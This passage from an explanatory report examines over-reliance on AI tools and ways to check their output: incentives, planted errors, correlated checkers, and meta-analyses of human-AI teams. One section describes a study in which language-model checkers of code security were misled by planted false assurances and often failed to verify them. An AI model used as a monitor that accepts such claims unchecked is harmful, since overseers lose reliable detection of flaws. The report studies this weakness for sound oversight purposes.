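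*First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which showing users a model's confidence brought their trust closer to its real accuracy. In another study it cites, on predicting diabetes, explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. Chatbots are a harder case. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models often sound confident and do not reliably express uncertainty. A confidence score can also be high when the underlying record is wrong, as the military's entry for the school in Minab was.

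### Incentives, feedback and planted errors

People have little reason to check carefully if their employer rewards them only for speed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes over-reliance on AI partly to such incentives. In an experiment with 180 participants, changing the incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and improved how well people and AI performed together. This is only indirect evidence about accountability at work, where a planner may have to justify a decision to a manager or an investigator months later.

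Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. People and AI together performed somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, but the researchers called the finding tentative.

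The life-support experiments suggest that training should include a tool's actual failures. In the first experiment, 43% of the students followed the aid's mistake despite a warning that it could be wrong. In the second, one early failure made such errors much less common. An earlier study with a similar task also found that people who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more thoroughly.

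An organisation can continue this training by planting errors in ordinary work, which also measures how well its checks perform. If a supervisor plants 20 errors and the checkers find 14, they are catching about 70%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If the checkers also find seven real errors, the plans probably contained about ten real errors in total. These estimates are reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Someone has to remove every planted error before anyone carries out the plan.

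### What a second person adds

None of these experiments tested a second human checker, but the benefit would be limited if checkers relied on the same sources as the tool. Suppose 20% of the tool's errors come from a shared source, such as an outdated map, and no checker can catch them. Each checker independently misses 30% of the remaining errors. One checker then misses 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 44% of all errors. Two together miss 20% + 0.3 × 0.3 × 80%, or about 27%, and three miss about 22%. Adding more checkers cannot bring the figure below 20%.

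Someone who ignored the shared source would underestimate how many errors several checkers would miss. One checker misses 44% of errors, so they might multiply 0.44 by itself and expect two checkers to miss 19% and three to miss 9%.

Giving the second checker a different source helps more than adding a third person. If the second checker uses a recent satellite image and misses 30% of all errors, whether or not they come from the old map, the two checkers together miss about 13%. The crew of Emirates flight 407 compared two sets of take-off speeds, but both came from the same laptop, and the comparison did not help.

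Extra checkers can also introduce errors into correct plans. In the table below, the tool gets ten of 1,000 plans wrong, and all the checkers use the same map. Each checker can change the plans and introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones they receive, and nobody fixes those errors.

| Checkers | Tool errors left | Correct plans spoiled | Wrong plans in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
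| 1 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 29.4 | 31.6 |

Each added checker corrects some of the tool's errors but spoils more plans than it fixes. This may still be worthwhile if the tool's errors are dangerous and the spoiled plans are merely slow. It would be better to let checkers flag a problem but not change the plan until someone has looked at the original source. Most mistaken objections would then delay a plan without spoiling it.

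### Using another model as the checker

A second model can check far more plans than a person can, but it may accept a tool's claims too easily. Liu and Gao tested this in October 2026 by asking language models to judge whether pieces of code had security flaws. They gave the models notes supposedly produced by another program, some of them deliberately false. A false assurance stated that the code contained a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. The models could have disproved either kind of note by reading the code.

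The study covered 11 model set-ups and 16,572 judgements. In the main tests, false assurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws in five of the set-ups, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of them. They improved it in two, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

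The model could usually spot the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately whether each claim was true, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The main problem was that it did not check assurances unless asked.

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first test, but on new code the gain was only 7 points and not statistically significant. Having the model assess the code before receiving the notes, as in cognitive forcing, raised accuracy by only about 5 points when the assurances were false.

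A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then gave a verdict in a second request that listed the claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance. The method requires twice as many requests. The check also rejected 45% of the true warnings about the code, so a planner should not let it delete warnings automatically.

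In planning, "this route has no low bridges" is an assurance, and "there may be a low bridge after 14 km" is an alarm. If other models behave like the ones in this study, a planner should ask for a separate check of the assurances in particular. But the models in this study could see all the code. A model with only a route and an outdated map cannot find a bridge that the map leaves out, and a second model using the same map will miss it too.

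Vaccaro and colleagues used a Claude model to check their 2026 review, in which AI agents running on GPT models had selected the studies and extracted the figures. Its decisions about which studies to keep matched the agents' for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers, but by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the papers could still contain such an error. The researchers warned that even models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

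### Whether people and AI do better together

This 2026 review is the largest meta-analysis of people and AI working together. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. The 2024 review, by the same three researchers, covered 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Both reviews express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary.

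| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| The person or the AI alone, whichever was better | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people working alone. But on average, combining a person and an AI gave worse results than using whichever of them was better alone.

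The 2026 review could use only 171 of its 1,955 results in the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may be because some small studies with disappointing results were never published. The review excluded rule-based tools, so its findings apply more to planning with a chatbot than with a flight computer.

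The averages combine very different results. In the 2024 review, when the person was better than the AI, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns with the same kind of interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The researchers suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

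Later work qualifies the poor average result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points with AI, even when the AI was weaker than a typical person. It calls this gain "synergy" but measures it against people working alone, so it does not contradict the finding that a strong AI may do better without them.

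Like a simple count of errors, these averages also ignore how severe each error is.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, which is too few for a firm result. The 2026 review found better joint performance when people and AI divided the work, but this comparison was also exploratory. In planning, software could test a route against every recorded limit while a person checks whether the records are still accurate, for example by calling someone who used the road that morning.
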